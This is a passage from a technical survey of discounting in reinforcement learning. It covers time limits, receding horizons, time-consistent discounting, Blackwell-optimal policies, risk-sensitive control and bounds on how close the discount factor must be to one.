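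If the deadline is real, the agent should be able to observe the remaining time. In one of the paper's test problems, jumping gives a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap that gives -1 per step, so the best policy is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time cannot learn this, and its best policy is never to jump. When the hopping robot could observe the time left in a 300-step run, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained distance but would have made it fall if the run had continued, so it would be a bad policy for an agent meant to keep walking.

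The error often does little harm. Pardo and colleagues note that episodes may be so long that the agent rarely reaches the limit, that observations such as distance travelled can roughly indicate the time, and that a low γ makes later rewards matter less. The correction depends on a reliable estimate at the cut-off. If short episodes always start in the same place, the agent may never visit the states that matter later, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

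### Plans that a receding horizon abandons

A receding horizon gives a reward full weight at delays of 0 to H−1 steps and no weight beyond. Unlike a fixed end date, this changes the relative weight of rewards on particular dates as time passes. With H = 10, a reward due on step 10 has no weight when the agent plans at step 0, but has the same weight as an immediate reward when it plans at step 1. The investing agent with H = 10 therefore plans at every step to invest four times and then stop, but it never stops. In this case, abandoning the plan increases its long-run reward.

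*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) characterises the schemes that avoid such changes of plan. An agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when the weights it uses at any later time are a positive multiple of the weights it gave the same future dates at the start. A fixed end date passes this test. If the weights depend only on the delay, let w(n) be the weight at delay n. After one step, a reward that was n+1 steps away is n steps away, so consistency requires w(n+1)/w(n) to be the same for every n. This makes w(n) proportional to γⁿ for some constant γ, so exponential discounting is the only consistent scheme of this kind. A receding horizon therefore fails the test, as does hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience with weights of 1/(1+κn) for some constant κ.

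Lattimore and Hutter show that changing plans can be disastrous by constructing an environment where an agent with a two-step horizon postpones its reward forever. They point out that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead but seldom show serious inconsistency, presumably because most games have a different reward structure.

A receding horizon does less harm when combined with discounting. Between one plan and the next, only the reward H steps away changes weight, from 0 to γᴴ, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that small changes in the weights cause only a small loss by the agent's original standard. In *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Chang (2022) cites a bound on the loss in infinite-horizon value that is proportional to γᴴ times the largest error in the value assigned to the end of the plan.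 With H = 500, γᴴ is 0.007 at γ = 0.99 but 0.61 at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the error in the end value can also grow like 1/(1−γ), which loosens the bound further.

Chang calls the choice of end value critical. A planner with H = 5 and γ = 0.9 rejects the investment if it assigns no value to what follows the plan, and accepts it if it values the continuing income at 2. Pardo and colleagues likewise include a value for what follows when training reaches a time limit. A longer horizon also helps, but *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for any effective horizon, some task requires a longer one.

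### What is lost when patience changes over time

An agent that discounts exponentially at every step can also become inconsistent if its γ changes over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a choice between 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. With γ = 0.95 at step 0, the rewards are worth 85.7 and 89.6, so the agent plans to wait for the 110. If γ has dropped to 0.75 by step 1, they are worth 56.3 and 46.4, so the agent switches to the 100.

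An agent that foresees its preferences changing can treat each later time step as a separate player with its own preferences. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the first player can take a value of 8 immediately or continue. Continuing would be worth 9 to the first player if the second player cooperated, but the second player prefers an option that leaves the first with 5. The first player therefore takes the 8. The natural solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy that no single player would want to deviate from, whatever has happened so far.

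Such an equilibrium always exists, but it lacks several conveniences of ordinary discounting. With a constant γ, one fixed action per state is enough, all optimal policies have the same value, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. When γ changes, the right action may depend on the date as well as the state. Different equilibria can also have different values, and the theory doesn't determine which one the players should choose. Gan and colleagues prove that even deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the general case. In one of their examples, γ is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 afterwards, and the first player's equilibrium action is one that no agent with a constant γ of 0.1 or 0.8 would take in that state.

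A designer who wants an agent to become more farsighted with age can avoid these problems by giving each time step a fixed weight. If the reward at step t always has weight 1/t², an agent at step 100 places about half of its remaining weight on the next 100 steps, and an agent at step 1,000 places about half on the next 1,000. The relative weights of any two future steps never change, so the agent keeps to its plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends this kind of discount function because it is time-consistent and has a growing effective horizon.

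## Blackwell-optimal policies

Any fixed discount factor is too low, and any fixed planning horizon too short, for some task. In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell studied policies that remain best however patient the agent becomes. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, at every γ above some threshold below 1, no other policy has a larger discounted value from any starting state. The late policy from the first example, which earns nothing for 100 steps and then 2 per step, is Blackwell-optimal because it beats the steady one at every γ above about 0.993.

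Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best average reward, since a policy's discounted value multiplied by 1−γ approaches its average reward as γ approaches 1. When several policies tie for the best average reward, some of them may not be Blackwell-optimal.

### Why a finite MDP always has one

A Blackwell-optimal policy exists because the last of Smallwood's intervals of γ extends up to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik give the full argument in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. It relies on the fact that each policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in γ.

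A small example shows where those polynomials come from. Take a machine that earns 1 per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. Under some fixed policy, a working machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each step, and a broken one starts working again with probability 0.5. The two values satisfy

v(working) = 1 + γ [0.9 v(working) + 0.1 v(broken)]

v(broken) = γ [0.5 v(working) + 0.5 v(broken)].

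Cramer's rule gives each unknown in a system of linear equations as a ratio of two determinants. A determinant is a sum of products of the system's coefficients. Here every coefficient is a constant, a multiple of γ, or the sum of the two, so both determinants are polynomials in γ. For the machine, the rule gives

v(working) = (1 − 0.5γ) / [(1−γ)(1−0.4γ)]

v(broken) = 0.5γ / [(1−γ)(1−0.4γ)].

Values in any finite MDP have this form, so, as explained earlier, the values of its fixed-action policies cross at only finitely many discount factors. Let γ̄ be the highest crossing below 1. No ranking changes between γ̄ and 1, so a fixed-action policy that is optimal at one γ in that range is optimal throughout it. This holds even when policies can randomise or depend on the history, because at every γ some fixed-action policy does at least as well as all of them.

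The argument proves that a last crossing exists but does not locate it. In *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, Sladký likewise describes Blackwell's original proof as nonconstructive.

### What average reward leaves undecided

Suppose an agent can enter a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step, either directly or after taking one step to collect a reward of 100. Both policies have an average reward of 1 per step, so the average-reward criterion does not favour collecting the 100. The discounted values are 1/(1−γ) for entering directly and 100 + γ/(1−γ) for collecting the 100 first. The second is larger by 99 at every γ, so only collecting first is Blackwell-optimal.

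In that example any discounting agent would also have chosen correctly. The choice depends on γ if the 100 is at the end of a detour, where the agent walks for 50 steps without reward, collects 100 on the next step and then enters the loop. Before discounting, the agent gives up 51 steps of loop reward to collect 100, a net gain of 49. It takes the detour only if γ exceeds about 0.976, so an agent with γ = 0.97 skips it. The long-run average reward is the same with or without the detour, but a Blackwell-optimal policy must take it.

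### The value as a series

A policy's discounted value has an expansion that separates its long-run income from everything else:

v = g/(1−γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

Here g is the average reward from the starting state, also called the gain. The bias, h, is the total by which rewards exceed or fall short of this average over the whole run. When the rewards follow a repeating cycle, that total keeps oscillating, and h is its long-run average. For the machine, g is 5/6, while h is about 0.28 if it starts out working and −1.39 if it starts out broken. At γ = 0.99, the first two terms add up to 83.61 for a working start and 81.94 for a broken one, and the exact values are 83.61 and 81.95.

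The full expansion is a Laurent series, a power series that may contain negative powers. Dewanto and Gallagher write it in powers of (1−γ)/γ, and its only negative-power term gives the average reward. The series converges only when γ is close enough to 1. Hordijk uses it to show that, for a Blackwell-optimal policy, (1−γ)v has a bounded derivative near γ = 1. The gap between this scaled value and the average reward therefore shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ.

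The expansion also helps explain why learning is slow at a high γ. At γ = 0.999, the average reward contributes 833.3 to the value of each machine state, while the biases differ by only 1.67. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that learning takes longer because the agent has to learn the large shared term as well as the small differences.

### A ladder of criteria

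When γ is close enough to 1, the first term on which two policies differ decides which is better. This is the basis of the series of tie-breaking criteria mentioned earlier, which starts with average reward and continues with the bias and the later terms. Arthur Veinott introduced these criteria in 1969. Their current name is d-sensitive optimality, with d = −1, 0, 1 and so on. A policy π\* is d-sensitive optimal if, for every other policy π and every starting state,

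(v(π\*) − v(π)) / (1−γ)ᵈ

has a limit of at least zero as γ approaches 1. With d = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1−γ, which leaves only the difference in average reward. With d = 0, it also compares the biases of policies with the same average. Each further step on the ladder adds one term.

The table gives pairs of reward streams that only a given rung can separate. In every pair except the first, all rewards after those listed are zero.

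| d | Better stream | Worse stream | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (average) | 1, 1, 1, … for ever | 0, 0, 0, … for ever | 1/(1−γ) |
| 0 (bias) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1−γ |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 | (1−γ)² |
| 3 | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 1 | (1−γ)³ |

At d = 1 the two streams have the same total, and the better one gives its reward earlier. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives a recursive definition that explains this. Each further term is the bias the policy would have if its reward in every state were minus the previous term. An agent still waiting for a reward of 1 has a bias of 1, so each step of waiting subtracts 1 from the next term. The ladder therefore still ranks earlier reward higher in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, but only to break ties.

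A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is d-sensitive optimal for every d, but in a finite MDP it is enough to check one sufficiently large d. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, cite Veinott's result that d = n−2 is enough with n states. They lower this to the order of √(n log W) for deterministic transitions and integer rewards of absolute value at most W. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give a bound of the order of √(n(1 + log W)). With 10,000 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, this bound is a constant times 100, compared with 9,998 from Veinott's result.

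The table suggests why so few rungs are enough. If two deterministic streams tie on many successive terms, the difference between their values must be divisible by a high power of 1−γ. A polynomial with small integer coefficients can be divisible by such a power only if it has a high degree, which requires many states.

### When a tiny long-run gain outweighs everything else

Because Blackwell optimality compares average rewards first, no finite one-off reward can make up for a lower average. Suppose an agent can receive either 100 on the first step and 1 on every later step, or 1.001 on every step. The second option is Blackwell-optimal, although it takes 99,000 steps to catch up, and it would still be optimal if the 100 were a million. A designer whose system will run for a year may not want this. *An axiomatic basis for Blackwell optimality* (Jonsson, 2017) gives axioms that imply the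 criterion in finite MDPs, but whether a designer's preferences satisfy such axioms depends on the task.

The example also shows that an arbitrarily small error in one estimated reward can change which policy is Blackwell-optimal. The higher-reward loop is optimal only when γ exceeds about 0.99999. As its advantage of 0.001 shrinks toward zero, the required γ approaches 1. When the advantage is exactly zero, collecting the 100 is best at every γ.

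### Why one optimal policy does not settle the choice of γ

The classical definition assigns a number to each Blackwell-optimal policy π: the lowest discount factor γ(π) from which π stays optimal all the way up to 1. Because of the ties described earlier, solving the discounted problem at a γ above γ(π) may still return a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik give the example of an agent that chooses once among three actions:

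| Action | Rewards | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, then nothing | 1 |
| a₂ | 0, 6, −8, then nothing | 6γ − 8γ² |
| a₃ | 0, 8/3, −16/9, then nothing | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

The value of a₂ exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The value of a₃ is 1 at γ = 3/4 and lower everywhere else. So a₁ is the only Blackwell-optimal action, and γ(a₁) is 1/2. But at γ = 3/4, a₃ is also optimal, so an algorithm may return it even though its undiscounted total is only 8/9.

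Grand-Clément and Petrik remove the problem by defining the Blackwell threshold, which they call the Blackwell discount factor. It is the smallest number strictly above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones at every γ. In the example it is 3/4. The existence proof above also shows that every finite MDP has one, because a policy that is optimal at any γ above the last crossing γ̄ remains optimal up to 1. The threshold can be well below γ̄ if the last crossing is between two poor policies.

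They point out that earlier work often confuses this threshold with γ(π), and that Dewanto and Gallagher use the threshold's symbol for γ(π). In a finite MDP, the difference matters less in practice than the definitions suggest. All Blackwell-optimal policies have identical values near γ = 1. Since those values are ratios of polynomials in γ, they are identical at every γ, and all these policies share one γ(π). Any other policy that is optimal above γ(π) must tie with them, which can happen at only finitely many discount factors, and a designer who picked γ at random would almost certainly miss those.

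Near a tie, however, an approximate algorithm can make the same mistake over a range of discount factors. In the example, a₃ falls short of a₁ by (16/9)(γ − 3/4)², so an algorithm with a tolerance of 0.001 may return a₃ at any γ between about 0.726 and 0.774. Choosing a discount factor above the threshold does not fully prevent this, as Denis's experiments just above a threshold showed.

A designer also cannot find the threshold by trying a few discount factors and checking whether the optimal policy stops changing. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, for any even number of points between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with two policies whose optimal policy switches at exactly those points. They make the first policy's value constant and fit a polynomial through the desired crossings to obtain the second policy's rewards. A policy that is optimal at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 may therefore be suboptimal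 at 0.9999. To rule this out, the designer needs information about the MDP, such as the number of states and the size of the rewards.

Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the threshold, unless it is zero, is a discount factor at which two policies that differ in only one state have equal values in that state. Bounding the threshold therefore requires comparing only pairs of policies that differ in one state, not all pairs.

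### Computing such a policy directly

Before anyone had a usable bound on the threshold, two methods avoided choosing a γ. One treats a discounted MDP as a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Its solution is the smallest values v(s) such that, for every state s and action a, v(s) is at least the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Smallwood in 1966, and later Hordijk and colleagues, kept γ as a symbol, so the entries of the program became Laurent series instead of numbers. The simplex algorithm still works because two series can be compared by the first term on which they differ. The method finds the intervals of γ on which one policy stays optimal and returns the policy for the last interval. It always finishes, but Grand-Clément and Petrik know of no bound on how long it takes.

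The other method works through Veinott's optimality criteria in order. It solves an optimality equation for the average reward, keeps only the actions that tie for the best, solves the equation for the bias among those, and continues with the later terms. A version by O'Sullivan and Veinott runs in polynomial time. It solves three linear programs for each of n+1 equations, where n is the number of states, so an MDP with 100 states requires 303 linear programs. A simpler version improves a policy step by step, but its published proof guarantees only that it eventually finishes. Grand-Clément and Petrik found no available implementation of either method. They attribute this to the difficulty of handling series or long chains of dependent subproblems.

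Computing Blackwell-optimal policies is harder when an opponent also chooses actions. Gaubert and colleagues report that step-by-step improvement with truncated Laurent series can take exponential time on deterministic two-player games. Allamigeon and colleagues describe finding a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell optimality in such games as an open problem. Existing polynomial-time methods for MDPs do not solve this problem.

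If an upper bound on the threshold is known, the designer can avoid all of this by setting γ to the bound and running any standard exact method for discounted problems. This is much simpler to program but practical only if the bound is not too close to 1.

### Finding one from data

Moving up the hierarchy of optimality criteria also requires deciding when two actions tie exactly, which is impossible with noisy estimates. Boone and Tuynman illustrate this with two policies whose long-run averages are 2 and 2+θ, where θ is unknown and may be zero. If θ is positive, the second policy is best. If θ is negative, the first is best. The first is also best if θ is exactly zero, because it earns a higher immediate reward from one of the states, but no amount of data can prove that θ is exactly zero.

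The HOPE algorithm treats actions as tied when their estimated difference is below a tolerance of t^(−1/4), where t is the number of steps observed so far. Random errors in the estimates typically shrink faster than this tolerance, so HOPE eventually recognises true ties. It also eventually detects real differences, because the tolerance shrinks to zero. Boone and Tuynman, who developed HOPE, prove that its probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero at every level of the optimality hierarchy, provided that the agent can reach every state from every other.

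It is harder for an algorithm to stop after finitely many steps and guarantee its answer at any chosen level of confidence. This is possible exactly when only one policy satisfies the optimality equations for both average reward and bias, and that policy is then also the only Blackwell-optimal one. The condition is the same for every criterion from average-reward to Blackwell optimality, so aiming only for the best average reward does not make more MDPs certifiable. In the example, a learner can certify its choice unless θ is zero, in which case it can keep recommending the right policy but never certify it.

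### Where finiteness matters

The existence proof fails if there are infinitely many policies to compare. Suppose an agent can stop after any number of steps k and receive a single payment of k/(k+1). After k steps, waiting one more is worthwhile only if γ exceeds 1 − 1/(k+1)². The best stopping time is 7 steps at γ = 0.98, 22 at 0.998 and 70 at 0.9998. Every stopping time eventually becomes too early as γ rises toward 1, and an agent that never stops receives nothing, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. The state must record how long the agent has waited, so there are infinitely many states.

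Having finitely many states and actions does not always guarantee a Blackwell threshold either. In the robust MDP mentioned earlier, where the designer plans for the worst of many possible transition probabilities, the values of two actions cross infinitely often. *Beyond discounted returns* shows that allowing the policy to depend on the history does not help. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a robust MDP does have a threshold if the set of possible probabilities has finitely many corners, as it does when the designer limits how far each probability may be from its estimate. The comparison then again involves finitely many ratios of polynomials.

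### Agents that care about risk

Everything so far assumes that the agent maximises an expected sum. A common alternative for an agent that dislikes risk is the entropic criterion, which scores a random total Z as

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ)].

For small θ, this is roughly the mean of Z plus θ/2 times its variance, so a negative θ penalises variability. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, explain why Blackwell's theorem does not extend to the risk-sensitive case. The values are no longer ratios of polynomials in γ, and the best discounted policy may have to change over time, which leaves infinitely many policies to compare.

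Discounting causes this change over time. It multiplies the stakes of a gamble i steps away by γⁱ, which affects the choice just as replacing θ with θγⁱ would. An agent that is averse to risk today therefore plans to be almost indifferent to it later.

*Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2024) gives an example with rounds of two steps each. In every round, a bold option gives a reward of 8 on the second step with probability 0.5. A cautious option gives 1 on the first step and, with probability 0.1, 8 on the second. With θ = −1 and γ = 0.5, the bold option scores 1.21 if chosen in every round, and the cautious option scores 1.53. The optimal policy, which is cautious in the first round and bold afterwards, scores 1.64. As γ rises, the cautious phase lengthens to 28 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about 270 at γ =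 0.999. The optimal policy keeps changing as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for all γ close to 1.

A weaker property still holds. For any given step n, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounted-optimal policy uses at step n achieves the best long-run risk-sensitive average when the agent follows it at every step. How close depends on n, and in the example no single discount factor works for all steps. Pitera and Stettner state this property for finite MDPs in which every action can lead from any state to any other in one step, and Bäuerle and colleagues prove it under a milder mixing condition. The theorem guarantees only the best average, so it does not recover the tie-breaking that makes Blackwell optimality more selective in the ordinary case.

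At any fixed γ, the optimal policy eventually settles into one permanent rule, a property known as ultimate stationarity. In the example, that rule is to be bold, because discounting makes distant stakes so small that risk hardly counts. But under the undiscounted criterion with θ = −1, always being cautious scores about 0.55 per step and always being bold about 0.35. So if a designer wanted a risk-averse agent for the long run, copying the rule the discounted policy settles into would give the worse of the two, even at a γ very close to 1. The right rule to copy would be the one for the first step.

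## How close to one the discount factor must be

Setting γ to an upper bound on the Blackwell threshold is practical only if the bound is not too close to 1. For problems with ten states, no randomness and whole-number rewards up to 10, a 2023 theorem requires an effective horizon of about 10¹⁷³ steps. A 2026 theorem reduces this to about 18,000.

### What a bound has to assume

No threshold for the discount factor below 1 works for every MDP, even among very small ones. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 1 per step forever, or leave and collect a single reward of W. Staying is worth 1/(1−γ), so it is the better choice only when the effective horizon exceeds W steps. Increasing W moves the threshold arbitrarily close to 1, even though the problem has only two states, two actions and no randomness. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that this can happen in an MDP of exactly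 that size. Rescaling the rewards to 1/W and 1 leaves the threshold unchanged, so a bound must depend on how finely the rewards are graded as well as how large they are.

The theorems therefore describe an MDP by three whole numbers, n, W and M. n is the number of states. W is the largest reward in absolute value after the designer multiplies all rewards by a constant to make them whole numbers. M is a common denominator of the transition probabilities, so it is 10 if every probability is a multiple of one tenth, and 1 if nothing is random. Multiplying the rewards can make W large. An earlier example offered either 100 once and then 1 per step, or 1.001 per step. Multiplying these rewards by 1,000 makes them whole numbers, so W is 100,000, and the threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of 99,000 steps.

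### Keeping two roots apart

The method starts from the fact that each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. If two policies have values N₁/D₁ and N₂/D₂, they tie when

N₁D₂ − N₂D₁ = 0.

The left-hand side is a polynomial, and every discount factor at which the policies tie is one of its roots. It also has a root at γ = 1, because both denominators contain the factor 1−γ. The threshold is at most the largest discount factor below 1 at which the policies tie, so it remains to show that a polynomial with a root at 1 cannot have another root too close to 1.

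With W = 10, comparing staying with leaving gives the polynomial (1−γ)²(10γ − 9), whose roots are 1 and 0.9. The threshold is 0.9.

Number theory limits how close two roots can be when the coefficients are whole numbers. Andersson and Miltersen used this idea for games in 2009. For MDPs, Grand-Clément and Petrik use a theorem that Rump published in 1979. Multiplying the polynomial by M²ⁿ makes its coefficients whole. It then has degree N = 2n−1, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most L = 2nRM²ⁿ4ⁿ, where R is the largest reward measured in units of 1/M. Rump's theorem implies that the threshold is below

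1 − 1/[2N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N].

This was the first reduction from average or Blackwell optimality to discounted optimality that made no assumption about how the states are connected. It is also so conservative that, in the example, it allows an effective horizon of up to 25 billion steps when the correct figure is 10.

The same formula covers robust MDPs whose set of possible probabilities has finitely many corners, as long as the probabilities at those corners are also multiples of 1/M. If the designer instead limits the total error across all of an action's probabilities, M has to be doubled.

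### Smaller polynomials

Rump's theorem separates any two roots of a polynomial, which is more than the problem needs, since one of the two is always 1. Gaubert and colleagues use results that only keep roots away from 1, and they also bound the coefficients more tightly. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down. Without randomness, they bound the threshold's effective horizon by

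24W × C(2n, n).

With randomness, their bound is

nW(2M)²ⁿ⁻¹ × C(2n−1, k) / 2ᵏ⁻², where k = ⌊2n/3⌋.

Allamigeon and colleagues shrink the polynomials by comparing only policies that differ in one state. This is enough because, at the threshold, some policy that is not Blackwell-optimal ties with one that is. Changing the Blackwell-optimal policy into the other, one state at a time, produces a chain of policies that are all optimal at that discount factor. Somewhere along the chain, a single change turns a Blackwell-optimal policy into one that isn't, and those two policies tie at the threshold.

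Comparing two such neighbours is much simpler than comparing two arbitrary policies. One can test whether a change in one state improves a policy by checking whether the agent gains from deviating there for one step and then returning to the old policy. This calculation uses the values of only one policy, so it involves one denominator instead of the product of two, and the degree falls from 2n−1 to at most n−1.

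They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which turns a root near γ = 1 into a root near ρ = 0. In the example with W = 10, the cubic polynomial becomes 9ρ − 1, whose root is ρ = 1/9.

A bound due to Cauchy then completes the argument. Let H be the largest coefficient in absolute value. After dividing out any power of ρ, the constant term is a nonzero whole number, so it is at least 1 in absolute value. If ρ is positive but less than 1/(2H), the other terms add up to less than 1 in absolute value and cannot cancel the constant term. So no positive root is smaller than 1/(2H). This step requires whole numbers because a fractional constant term could be arbitrarily small.

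Allamigeon and colleagues show that H is at most 2WMⁿ⁻¹ × C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋), so the threshold's effective horizon is at most

1 + 4WMⁿ⁻¹ × C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋).

The table gives upper bounds on the effective horizon at the threshold, computed from the three sets of formulas for problems with W = 10.

| | 2 states, M = 1 | 10 states, M = 1 | 10 states, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁷³ | 10⁵⁷² |
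| Gaubert and colleagues (2025) | 1,440 | 4.4 × 10⁷ | 8.9 × 10²⁹ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues (2026) | 121 | 18,481 | 1.8 × 10¹³ |

The last two bounds also hold for two-player games in which the players control different states, because fixing one player's policy leaves an ordinary MDP for the other.

### Slower growth without randomness

All of these formulas grow at least exponentially with the number of states. For deterministic problems, Gaubert and colleagues found two ways to improve on them when n is large and the rewards are modest.

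By the earlier result, only about √(n log W) rungs of the ladder of criteria matter in a deterministic problem. The bound for rung d is 24W × C(2n, d+4) when d+4 ≤ n, which grows only as a power of n for fixed d. Together, these give an effective horizon of at most the order of exp(c√n log n) for fixed W and some constant c.

The other uses the Mahler measure of a polynomial, which is the product of the absolute values of its leading coefficient and of every root whose absolute value is above 1. If the measure is small, no root except 1 itself can be very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues found that the theorem behind this step had been published without a necessary condition, and they proved a corrected version. For a fixed W, the resulting bound has the same order of growth as the ladder. When W is extremely large compared with n, Cauchy's simpler bound is the best of the three.

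Neither refinement helps a designer with a particular problem, because the theorems don't specify their constants. The refinements also don't extend to problems with random transitions. The introduction to the 2026 paper gives exp(c√n log n) as the worst order among earlier upper bounds without limiting the statement to deterministic problems, but the theorems support it only for deterministic problems, and such a bound would be false with random transitions.

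### A lottery that only a very patient agent enters

The reason is an example from the same paper, told here with the signs reversed so that the agent maximises reward. An agent can stay where it is for nothing, or pay 2W−1 for a lottery ticket. The ticket has to survive n−1 draws in a row, each with a chance of 1/M, and the agent returns to the start as soon as one fails. If all succeed, the agent receives 1 per step forever. A ticket therefore wins with probability 1/Mⁿ⁻¹, and buying one is worthwhile only if

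γⁿ⁻¹/(1−γ) > (2W−1)Mⁿ⁻¹.

The effective horizon must exceed (2W−1)Mⁿ⁻¹. For ten states with W = M = 10, this is 19 billion steps, about a thousandth of the upper bound in the table. Both bounds contain the same power of M and differ mainly by the factor C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋), a gap that Allamigeon and colleagues leave as an open problem. They also prove that their limits on the polynomials' degree and coefficients are essentially the best possible, so a better bound would require a different argument or extra structure in the problem.

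Earlier examples showed that the effective horizon may have to be of order 2^(n/3). In one of them, by Boros and colleagues in 2013, only one state has random transitions. The lottery needs a longer horizon even with fair coins, since it requires more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps when M = 2 and W = 1.

The example also shows how extreme Blackwell-optimal behaviour can be. In the ten-state version, the agent pays 19 per ticket and needs a billion tickets on average before it wins an income of 1 per step. Few designers would want a system to do this, and a γ far below the threshold would prevent it.

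Deterministic problems can be hard in a different way. Any polynomial with whole-number coefficients can be turned into a problem where the agent chooses between staying put for no reward and walking round a loop whose rewards are those coefficients. If the polynomial has a root between 0 and 1, the threshold is the largest such root. For example, the earlier polynomial 4 − 13γ + 10γ² gives a threshold of 0.8. A hard problem therefore needs small coefficients that produce a root just below 1. Allamigeon and colleagues find polynomials that require an effective horizon of more than W × exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)) for infinitely many n. This bound grows faster than any power of n but much more slowly than the upper bound. Closing the gap appears to require progress on an old question about polynomials.

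### Settling for the best average

A designer who cares only about the long-run average, and not about the tie-breaking that Blackwell optimality adds, can use a much shorter effective horizon when the problem has no randomness. Zwick and Paterson proved in 1996 that a horizon of 8Wn³ is enough for every discounted-optimal policy to have the best average reward. With n = 10 and W = 10, that is 80,000 steps, or γ = 0.9999875. Allamigeon and colleagues lowered the bound to 1 + 4W × C(n+1, 3) for n of at least 5, which gives 6,601 steps in the same example.

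At this size, the newest bound for full Blackwell optimality, 18,481, is below Zwick and Paterson's figure. The advantage of aiming only for the best average appears as n grows. With 100 states and W = 10, the bound for the best average is about 6.7 million steps, while the explicit bound for Blackwell optimality is about 8 × 10³⁰.

Randomness removes most of this advantage. Gaubert and colleagues could bound the lower rungs only for stochastic problems in which every policy settles into a single set of recurring states. Allamigeon and colleagues drop that condition, but the bound for every rung still contains the factor Mⁿ⁻¹. With ten states, W = 10, M = 10 and a single recurring set, their bound for the best average is 6.6 × 10¹² steps, only about a third of the bound for Blackwell optimality. The exponential growth is unavoidable, because buying tickets is also the only policy with the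 best average reward in the lottery.

### What a high discount factor costs

The running time of standard methods depends on the effective horizon. Value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update, needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to it. For policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to better actions, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, cite a limit of

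6m/(1−γ) × ln(n/(1−γ))

rounds, where m is the number of available transitions. On small problems, policy iteration usually stops far sooner. It never returns to a policy it has left, so with ten states and two actions in each it ends within 1,024 rounds at any γ.

When the rewards and transition probabilities are unknown, an agent has to learn from experience. Gaubert and colleagues report that for some methods based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, the number of samples needed grows as the cube of the effective horizon. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999875 makes the effective horizon 800 times longer, so by that guarantee the agent needs about 512 million times as many samples.

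If the MDP is known, linear programming avoids most of the extra computation, because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ and not on the effective horizon. Even under the 2023 bound, γ needs only polynomially many digits, so Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell-optimal policies. But the algorithm needs exact arithmetic. Double-precision numbers cannot represent anything between 1 and about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. With 20 states, W = 10 and M = 10, the 2026 bound exceeds 10²⁶, so a program that stored the corresponding γ in double precision would round it to exactly 1.

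### Are the worst cases typical?

The hard deterministic examples depend on carefully chosen rewards, so one might expect them to be rare. Asadi and colleagues test this with a smoothed analysis. They study how high the threshold is likely to be when an adversary chooses a deterministic problem with rewards between −1 and 1, and independent random noise is then added to every reward.

The probability that the effective horizon at the threshold exceeds x is at most

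92m²n²(φ+1) × [1 + ln(mx)/θ] / x,

where φ is the greatest density of the noise and θ describes how quickly large noise becomes unlikely. Apart from the logarithm, the risk falls in proportion to 1/x, and the horizon needed for a fixed level of confidence grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The proof relies on near-ties being rare. With all other rewards fixed, the agent's loss from a wrong action is close to zero only if the reward for that action falls in a short interval, and spread-out noise seldom puts it there. A similar argument shows that the long-run averages available from two states are either equal or unlikely to be very close. Without either kind of near-tie, the best policy stays the same over a wide range of γ below 1.

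The guarantee is useful mainly for large problems. With 100 states, 200 transitions and noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, an effective horizon of about 10¹⁴ steps is enough with 99% probability. The explicit worst-case bound, for rewards in tenths without noise, is 8 × 10³⁰ steps. With 10 states and 20 transitions, the bound with noise is about 8 billion steps, far above the worst-case bound of 18,481. The constants in the proof are generous, so typical thresholds may be much lower than either calculation suggests.

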